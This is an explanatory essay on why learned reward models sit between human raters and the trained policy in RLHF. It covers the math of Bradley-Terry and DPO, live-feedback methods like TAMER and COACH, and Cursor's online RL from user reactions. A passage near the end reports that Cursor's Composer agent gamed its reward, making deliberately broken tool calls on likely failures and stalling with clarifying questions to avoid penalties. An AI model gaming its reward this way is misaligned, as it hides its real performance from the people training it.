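# Why learned reward models stand between human raters and the policy

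## Basic terms and the argument for a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgments to give numerical scores to another model's outputs. Developers use reward models to train systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People judge a limited number of outputs, the reward model learns from those judgments to score other outputs, and the system in training learns from the scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models.

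Once people have judged some of a system's outputs, those judgments could train the system directly, without a reward model in between. The argument for adding a reward model rests on four premises, which use some terms that need defining first.

The running example is summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model being trained is called the **policy**. Given a post, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until the summary ends. The probability of a summary is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*,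 Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026)rely on the same terms, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

A **comparison** is one human judgment of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. In the example, a labeler reads a post and two summaries of it and picks one. Researchers mostly ask for comparisons rather than scores on an absolute scale because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people can compare consistently much more easily than they can score consistently. The winning output need not be good, only better than the alternative, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. Comparisons are also noisy. When two of Stiennon and colleagues' labelers judged the same pair of summaries, they agreed 72% of the time.

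### From comparisons to scores

Training requires a score for a single summary, while a comparison only ranks two. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each output *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

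Suppose one summary scores 2.0 and another 1.0. Then *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the first summary 73% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%, since the gap is the same. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The zero point is arbitrary, so developers fix it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

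The usual starting point is to assume a single hidden score per output, which is a simplification because raters differ in taste. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that this assumption is unreasonable for labels pooled across many people, but adopts it for most of its analysis.

The standard **reward model** is itself a language model with one part changed. Developers take a copy of a trained language model, remove the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and put in a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the whole network so that its scores, passed through the Bradley-Terry formula, predict the labelers' choices. Writing *y⁺* for the output that the labeler preferred and *y⁻* for the one the labeler rejected, the quantity to minimize is

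$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\big]$$

where the expectation is an average over the collected comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it in a few lines: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the labeler actually chose. Take the two summaries again. If the labeler picks the one scored 2.0, the loss on that comparison is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler picks the other, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step widens or narrows the gap in proportion to the error. The push on the gap has a strength of 0.27 when the prediction was right and 0.73 when it was wrong, so surprising labels move the model most.

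The fitted network takes any post and any summary as input, so it can score summaries that no labeler has read. The rest of the procedure depends on this.

### Training the policy on the scores

The policy starts as a copy of a **reference model**, typically a language model that has already learned from human-written examples of the task. Training then aims to raise the average score of the policy's outputs without moving the policy too far from where it began. In the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

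$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The second term is the **KL penalty**. For a single summary, it subtracts β log(π / π_ref) from the score. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. If training makes each token of a 40-token summary 10% more probable, the whole summary becomes about 45 times as probable, and the deduction is 0.05 × log 45, or 0.19 points. The deduction is small for small shifts and grows as the policy moves further from the reference model.

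Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse into producing a single kind of high-scoring output. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores can be trusted to some extent. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful style, they also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only the style.

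Reinforcement learning is the method for pursuing this objective. A summary consists of discrete words, so no one can directly compute how a slight change in the policy's parameters would alter the score through the text. Instead, the policy writes several summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. One common version, group relative policy optimization, compares each score with the group's average, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. If four summaries score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and their relative scores are +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update raises the probability of every token in the top summary, leaves the second summary alone and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other two. *Efficient Exploration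 at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) works with pairs and uses the Bradley-Terry probability minus one half. For scores of 2.0 and 1.0, that gives the better summary a relative score of +0.23 and the worse one −0.23.

These updates are crude because a single score for a whole summary doesn't show which words made it good or bad, so the update raises or lowers the probability of every word alike. It takes a great many samples for useful words to be reinforced more than the words that merely appeared beside them, which is why reinforcement learning needs so many scored outputs.

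A reward model can also improve results without further training of the policy. In **best-of-n** sampling, the policy writes *n* summaries of the same post, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Every answer therefore requires *n* samples. Researchers like to use the method to test reward models, because raising *n* strengthens the selection in a controlled way. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving at a smaller *n*, and at a markedly lower quality, than those selected by the reward models.

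### Three arrangements

Human judgments can reach the policy by three routes.

Under **live human reward**, a person's rating of an output is used directly as its reward. In the summarization example, a labeler would rate each summary as soon as the policy wrote it, and the rating would replace *r* in the update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to early work on interactive agents, including a method called COACH, in which a human trainer reacts to what the agent is doing. The agent in such a system learns only while the trainer is giving feedback.

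The arrangement described so far uses an **explicit reward model**, a separate network with its own scoring layer that stands between the labelers and the policy. People label some outputs, and the network scores the rest.

The remaining route is a **direct fit to comparisons**. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, adjusts the policy with a loss much like the one above and trains no separate scorer. This is possible because the policy's own probabilities already imply a score for each summary. The more probable the policy makes a summary relative to the reference model, the higher the score. This score, β log(π / π_ref), is the policy's **implicit reward** for the summary, and DPO fits the implicit rewards to the labelers' choices.

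The training loss and the source of preference judgments are separate choices, and real systems can combine a direct loss with judgments from an explicit reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues, for instance, ran DPO on pairs of outputs that a reward model, rather than people, had ranked. A fair test of whether reward models are worth having must therefore account for both the loss and the source of the judgments.

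### Offline, online and on-policy

The three arrangements also differ in which outputs the policy learns from and when those outputs are judged. An output is **on-policy** if it comes from the current version of the policy, and **off-policy** if it comes from an earlier version, another model or a human writer. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean only that the outputs come from the current family of models.

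Training is **offline** when it uses a set of comparisons fixed before policy training begins. DPO in its original form is offline, so the policy doesn't need to generate outputs during training. Training is **online** when a human or model judge assesses on-policy outputs as training proceeds. There is a continuous scale between the two, which Lanchantin and colleagues define by the number of updates, *s*, between refreshes of the model that generates the outputs. With *s* = 1, every batch comes from the latest policy. With *s* = 10 or 100, the outputs come from a slightly outdated policy, which they call semi-online training. If the model is never refreshed, training is offline.

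The literature uses "online" and "offline" inconsistently, which matters particularly for reward models. A team might collect all its human comparisons in advance, fit a reward model to them and then run reinforcement learning. Asghari and colleagues call this "offline RLHF" because the human labels are fixed. Swamy and colleagues class it as online because the reward model scores new outputs throughout training. By the definitions above, it is online training with offline human data. A team can also ask people to compare the policy's latest outputs during training, but this costs more. Ziegler and colleagues did this and had to pause training whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

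### The argument in four premises

The case for putting a reward model between people and the policy runs as follows.

1. **Training needs far more judgments than people can give.** Christiano and colleagues called human feedback as a direct reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 human comparisons, and their policy went through a million scored summaries.

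2. **A model fitted to few judgments scores unrated outputs well enough.** "Well enough" is a practical standard. The scores may be wrong in places, provided that a policy which raises them also produces outputs that people prefer. If so, outputs without labels become useful for training: Kaufmann and colleagues describe the arrangement as semi-supervised learning, with labeled outputs teaching the reward model and unlabeled ones improving the policy.

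3. **This uses labels better than fitting the policy directly.** On its face the premise is odd. Swamy and colleagues observe that a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that went into it, and that sampling from the policy adds none. Any advantage has to come from somewhere else. Their candidate is a **generation-verification gap**, the case in which judging an output is simpler than producing a good one, so that the same labels might suffice to learn the judging and not the producing.

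4. **The exploitable errors it adds can be contained.** Stiennon and colleagues concede that their reward model "isn't a perfect representation" of what labelers prefer. Reinforcement learning seeks out high scores, including those that the reward model awards by mistake, and training can pass the point where a higher score still means a better output (overoptimization). The KL penalty is one means of containment, and fresh human comparisons on current outputs are another.

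If people cannot supply enough judgments and a model can stand in for them, a reward model is better than live human reward. This does not show that a reward model is better than DPO, which also uses a fixed stock of comparisons and doesn't need anyone to rate a million summaries. The argument against DPO depends on premise 3, and someone who accepted the other three premises could still have no reason to train a separate scorer. Premise 4 is also a comparative claim. A policy can exploit weaknesses in human raters and direct losses too, so only the additional errors a reward model introduces count against it.

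## The shortage of human judgments and the use of ratings as a live reward

Premise 1 is a claim about quantities, so simple arithmetic can partly test it. A policy produces hundreds of thousands of outputs during training, and a person needs seconds or minutes to judge each one. The size of the gap depends on the task, who does the judging and how informative each judgment is.

### The thousandfold estimate

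Christiano and colleagues built a system in which three processes ran at once. In the first, the policy acted in a game or a physics simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward. The second took pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and sent them to a person, who picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. The third fitted the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far. Because the processes ran asynchronously, the policy could keep learning from the latest reward model while a person compared clips.

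On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained with the true reward. For seven Atari games, the researchers collected 5,500 comparisons per game. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, so a run needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. The method also worked for tasks with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour.

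The Atari results were uneven. In Breakout and Space Invaders the policy improved but never matched training on the game score, even when Christiano and colleagues replaced the human labels with simulated ones that followed the score exactly. In Q\*bert the simulated labels eventually worked, but the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. In the driving game Enduro, labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the resulting policy beat one that a comparable algorithm had trained on the game score. Each of these human-label results comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

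Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model cut the human interaction required by roughly three orders of magnitude. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, since their main experiments include no run on live human reward. It could come from comparing five hours of labeling with the 500 to 5,000 hours of play they had in mind, which is 100 to 1,000 times as long. They put five hours of labeling at about $36, at the US minimum wage. At that wage, paying a person to watch and rate 5,000 hours of play would cost about $36,000 for one game. They put a day of computing for one Atari run at about $25. Since labels already cost about as much as computing, they concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns.

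### A million comparisons at recent prices

Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a project that collected human comparisons to train reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair. Together they completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

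Suppose a training run needs a million comparisons, one for each pair of outputs that the policy learns from. This number is assumed but realistic, since Stiennon and colleagues' policy was trained on a million scored summaries. At the Skywork prices, the comparisons would cost $100,000 to $700,000. Collecting them at the Skywork team's pace would take 333 to 500 weeks, or six to ten years.

The price is less troubling than the time. A company that trains large models can afford $700,000 at least once, but it would have to pay again for every new run, because a policy trained with different settings writes different outputs, and those need fresh judgments. A reward model, once fitted, can score the outputs of many runs. The estimate of six to ten years assumes one small team, but a company could hire more people. A hundred such teams, or up to 2,000 people, would need only three to five weeks.

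Hiring more people does less to reduce delay, because policy updates happen in sequence and each one needs judgments of the current policy's outputs. With 1,000 people on call day and night, the million comparisons could be split into 1,000 rounds in which each person judges one pair. If the slowest person in each round took five minutes, training would still be idle for 83 hours. Real labelers also sleep and take breaks, and Ziegler and colleagues had to pause training for late labels at a far smaller scale. A reward model needs only one pass through a network to score each output.

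Human judgments are also inconsistent. When Liu and colleagues had people relabel pairs from their human-verified set without help from language models, the new labels matched the old ones 81% of the time for pairs with a fairly objective answer and 76% for subjective ones. Agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' labelers was slightly lower, at 72%. This noise also affects reward models, which train on the same labels, but it does more damage when each judgment goes straight into a policy update.

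### A policy gradient with a person supplying the reward

Reinforcement learning does not mathematically require a reward model. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that the most straightforward way to use human feedback is to treat people's ratings directly as samples of the reward. The policy gradient update makes this possible.

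The average reward of the policy's outputs is the sum over all possible outputs of π(y | x) r(x, y). To find out how that average changes with the policy's parameters θ, differentiate the sum. Only π depends on θ, and the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π. The result is again an average over the policy's own outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

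The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make output *y* more probable. The reward sets how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The formula doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from any source, including a person who reads and rates the output. The rating doesn't have to be exact either. If ratings of an output average out to *r*, using single ratings in place of *r* leaves the expected update unchanged. The only firm condition is that the outputs come from the policy being updated, so each update requires ratings of new outputs.

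Labelers' comparisons can also serve directly as the reward. For the two summaries with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the pairwise update in Asghari and colleagues' system gave +0.23 to the better summary and −0.23 to the worse. Without the reward model, a labeler could compare the two summaries, and the one they picked would get +0.5 and the other −0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeler picks the better summary 73% of the time, so that summary's average reward is 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5, which is again +0.23. Over many labelers, the two procedures push the policy in the same direction with the same strength.

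A single labeler, however, gives the better summary either +0.5 or −0.5, and 27% of the time the update goes the wrong way. These individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.44, about twice their average of 0.23, so it takes around 15 comparisons before the average is two standard errors above zero. For summaries only 0.2 points apart, the labeler prefers the better one 55% of the time, the average reward falls to 0.05, and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 400. Once the gap is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

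Training does not need to show the same pair to 400 people, because errors on different pairs also cancel over many updates. It still needs many judgments in total, especially since pairs sampled from one policy tend to be close in quality, and close pairs require the most judgments. The reward model helps here because it has already pooled the labelers' noisy choices over many similar outputs, and it returns the same +0.23 every time it scores the pair. If its scores are wrong, though, it also repeats the same error every time, and more sampling will not average that error out. With few judgments, a steady and slightly wrong signal can be more useful than a noisy one that is right on average, though the reverse may be true with very many judgments.

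### How TAMER and COACH read a trainer's feedback

Before language models, researchers studied live feedback mainly on robots and small simulated agents, with a trainer watching and reacting to what the agent did. Two of their methods, TAMER and COACH, are based on different assumptions about what the trainer means by pressing a feedback button.

TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats each signal from a human trainer as a sample of a reward function. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system learns to predict the trainer's signal for each situation and action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. TAMER is therefore an early reward model, trained on live signals instead of comparisons. It looks only one step ahead, on the view that a trainer's approval already accounts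 for later consequences.

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, learns no such predictor. It treats the signal as an estimate of the action's **advantage**, meaning how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *Q* is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the policy, and *V* is the average of *Q* over the policy's choices. Suppose a mediocre action is worth 5. Its advantage, *Q* − *V*, is +3 for a beginner whose actions average 2, but −3 for a learner who has improved to an average of 8. The group-relative scores used to train language models also estimate the advantage. COACH puts the trainer's signal *f* directly into the policy gradient, so each update is proportional to *f* ∇ log π(a | s).

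MacGlashan and colleagues tested which reading fits people better by asking participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant, and in the third it took the same passable route for everyone. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round received an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the passable one and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. The step was identical in all three cases, but people had come to expect different behavior.

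This is a problem for any reward model that learns from ratings given during training. When raters praise an action early on and criticize the same action later, both ratings enter the data, and the model fits something in between. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the labeler sees the alternative on the screen and doesn't have to rely on a remembered standard.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried both methods on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned all five target behaviors, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER also forgot what it had learned when, after many quick rewards for staying still, one weaker reward for the same action lowered the predicted value and the robot began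 to move. The trainer was a co-author of the paper and knew which feedback strategies COACH was designed for, so the comparison is best read as a demonstration.

Timing was a problem even here. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and in that time this robot made 6 to 24 more decisions. COACH credits the feedback to an action a fixed number of steps back and spreads some of it over earlier actions. The right delay depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, used a delay of one step, lasting just over a second, while the original used six steps, lasting a fifth of a second in total. Matching a rating to a written answer is trivial because the rating is attached to the text, but the wait for a rating grows from a fraction of a second to minutes.

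Some theory supports training a policy this way, without first inferring a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, COACH's updates follow the policy gradient and converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Real feedback won't match the advantage exactly. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered trainers who base their feedback on whether the action was right, on its immediate reward or on its advantage. They found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under these schemes and proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges under all three.

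Proofs of convergence show where training ends up, but not how many ratings it takes to get there, which is the subject of premise 1. The wheeled robot made at most about 3,600 decisions in two minutes, choosing among five actions using hand-built image features. Christiano and colleagues judged live training of this kind infeasible for Atari games.

### Translation ratings, used directly and through a learned estimator

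Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) ran a more direct test in machine translation, reported in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a German-to-English system trained on general text and tried to adapt it to TED talks, using human ratings of only 800 translations. In one arrangement, they used the ratings directly as the reward, making each rated translation more probable in proportion to its rating. In the other, they fitted a reward model to the ratings, had the policy write new translations and trained it on the predicted scores. They repeated both arrangements with simulated ratings, computed by comparing translations with a professional reference. They measured success with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference.

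| Source of the reward | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| 800 translations with human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| 800 translations with simulated ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model fitted to simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated ratings of new translations | 32.5 |

Using the ratings directly produced a gain of only half a point, while using the reward model produced a gain of 1.1 points. But the comparison favors the reward model, because Kreutzer and colleagues also trained it on 90,000 automatically scored translations from outside the TED data to keep it from memorizing so few ratings. The direct method did not have this extra data. Its ratings also came from a fixed log rather than from live raters, so the policy never received a human rating of anything it wrote during training.

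In the rows with simulated ratings, replacing people with a consistent program left the result of direct use at 27.5, while giving the policy unlimited ratings of whatever it wrote raised it to 32.5. The main obstacle in this experiment was therefore the shortage of rated outputs, as stated in premise 1, rather than the noise in each rating. The reward model recovered only 0.6 points of the 5-point gap between 800 ratings and unlimited ratings. It helped even though its scores correlated only weakly with translation quality (a rank correlation of about 0.22 in absolute value).

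The raters agreed poorly with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.23 with five-point ratings and 0.24 with comparisons. After Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for each person's habit of rating high or low, the five-point figure rose to 0.28, and ratings produced a better reward model than comparisons did. Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons easier to give consistently, so the advantage of comparisons seems to depend on the task.

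A company with many users can collect plenty of ratings, but training on them may not improve its model. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of about 69,000 product titles. Training directly on those ratings produced a BLEU score of 28.19, slightly below the starting system's 28.38, and training on randomly shuffled ratings produced the same 28.19. Using a reward model did not solve the problem. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the stars, and it gave high scores to translations with serious faults.

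The shoppers' star ratings apparently didn't measure translation quality. Half the titles had a perfect score, and when three bilingual experts rated a sample of 1,000, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). One accurate title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. A shopper's rating might reflect the photograph, the product or the whole transaction. The experts hardly agreed with one another either, so the task was poorly suited to star ratings.

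Clicks were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers assumed that a good translation would contain the words of the query, and they rewarded the policy for each matching word. The share of title words that matched the query rose from 46% to 68%. But most of that gain came from training on the logged translations, which alone raised the share to 63%. That training also raised BLEU from 28.4 to 34.4, and the click-based reward brought it only to 34.5. A system trained on a large amount of feedback can thus appear to have learned from the feedback when it has mostly learned from the text that came with it.

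### Products that collect verdicts for free

The strongest case against premise 1 is a product whose users judge its outputs as they use it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the feature handled over 400 million requests a day and that they were training it on which suggestions users accepted and rejected.

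Most of those requests don't lead to a visible suggestion, so there are fewer verdicts than requests. Even if only one request in a hundred led to an acceptance or a rejection, users would give four million verdicts a day. The Skywork annotators would need at least 25 years to supply that many.

Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user accepts is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

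$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

So showing a suggestion earns a higher average reward than staying silent only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. With a 40% chance the average reward is +0.15, and with a 10% chance it is −0.15. The working version also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The team considered training a separate model to predict acceptance and using it to filter out weak suggestions. They note that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had such a filter in 2022, built from 11 features and apparently designed to predict acceptance. They chose the policy gradient instead because they wanted Tab to use what it had already learned about code to avoid producing bad suggestions. No separate model estimates the chance of acceptance, but they presume that the policy has learned something equivalent internally.

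The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the two figures nearly cancel (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer. The improvement seems to come mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have dismissed. That is useful in an editor, but it is a narrower improvement than writing better code. The comparison is also with the previous Tab model, not with one trained through a reward model on the same data.

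Even with this much feedback, each training step is slow. The policy gradient needs outputs from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, so 1,000 steps would take two to three months. With so few steps possible, each one has to draw on a great many verdicts, which is also necessary because the verdicts are noisy.

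In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, which carries out longer instructions and edits whole files. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect billions of tokens from real use, turn users' responses into rewards, then update, test and release the model. The gains in a comparison on live users were modest. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The team says that the signal is noisy and needs large batches before progress is visible. It gives no reward values for Composer and doesn't specify whether another model helps to turn responses into rewards. If one does, Composer is not a pure case of live human reward.

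Tab does not need a reward model because several conditions hold together. Its suggestions are short, and users react almost at once. They have a reason to react honestly, since an accepted suggestion goes into their own code. Their reactions are also close to what Tab's developer wants to improve, unlike eBay's star ratings. A bad suggestion distracts the user only for a moment, so the policy can experiment. A medical assistant could not reasonably test doubtful answers on patients to see which ones they accept. Even eBay's researchers preferred to learn from old logs, partly to avoid showing shoppers inferior translations.

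An acceptance is still a quick decision about something that looks right, so it doesn't show whether a bug will surface a week later or whether a colleague can maintain the code. When the policy shows nothing, the reward is zero whether or not the user would have welcomed a suggestion, so the data doesn't record missed opportunities. Rejections can also be ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open project, modeled on Cursor's method, that trains on user reactions without a reward model. The project counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds, so it records a rejection when a programmer checks a long suggestion for 11 seconds and then accepts it.

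Composer's reward had two gaps of this sort. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues closed the first gap by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. In both cases, people were still judging the agent's real work, but the rules that converted their behavior into rewards were faulty. Any system that learns from product signals needs such rules, with or without a reward model.

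Free user feedback may also become scarcer as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users mostly respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less often, with each response covering a complete result. They think this feedback will be clearer, but there will be much less of it per hour of the agent's work.

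## Fitting the policy directly to human comparisons

Cursor's Tab can do without a reward model because its users constantly judge its suggestions. Most developers have only a fixed set of comparisons. Their main alternative to a reward model is DPO, which trains the policy directly on those comparisons with a single loss. A strong argument for DPO is that, under certain assumptions, it produces exactly the same policy as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, which would make the reward model unnecessary.

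### From the KL-penalized objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalized objective that reinforcement learning pursues with a reward model. For a single prompt *x* it is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula. Multiply each output's probability under the reference model by exp(*r*/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

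$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Solving the formula for *r* and substituting the result into *J* gives β log *Z*(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum.

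Suppose the reference model gives two summaries the same probability, and their scores are 2.0 and 1.0. With β = 1, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring summary *e*¹ (about 2.7) times as probable as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is *e*¹⁰ (about 22,000).

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because *Z*(x) is a sum over every possible summary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and summaries of up to 47 tokens, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ of them. DPO avoids the sum by using the formula in reverse. Solved for the score, it becomes

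$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the scores of two outputs to the same prompt, and β log *Z*(x) appears in both scores, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\Big)$$

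This equation links the labelers' choices to the optimal policy without a separate score. The remaining step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown optimal one, and to adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

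This is the reward model's training loss with implicit rewards in place of the scores.

For example, partway through training with β = 0.1, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) might be +2 for the summary the labeler chose and −3 for the one the labeler rejected. The policy then makes the chosen summary about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. This implies a probability of σ(0.5), or about 62%, that the labeler picks the chosen summary, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

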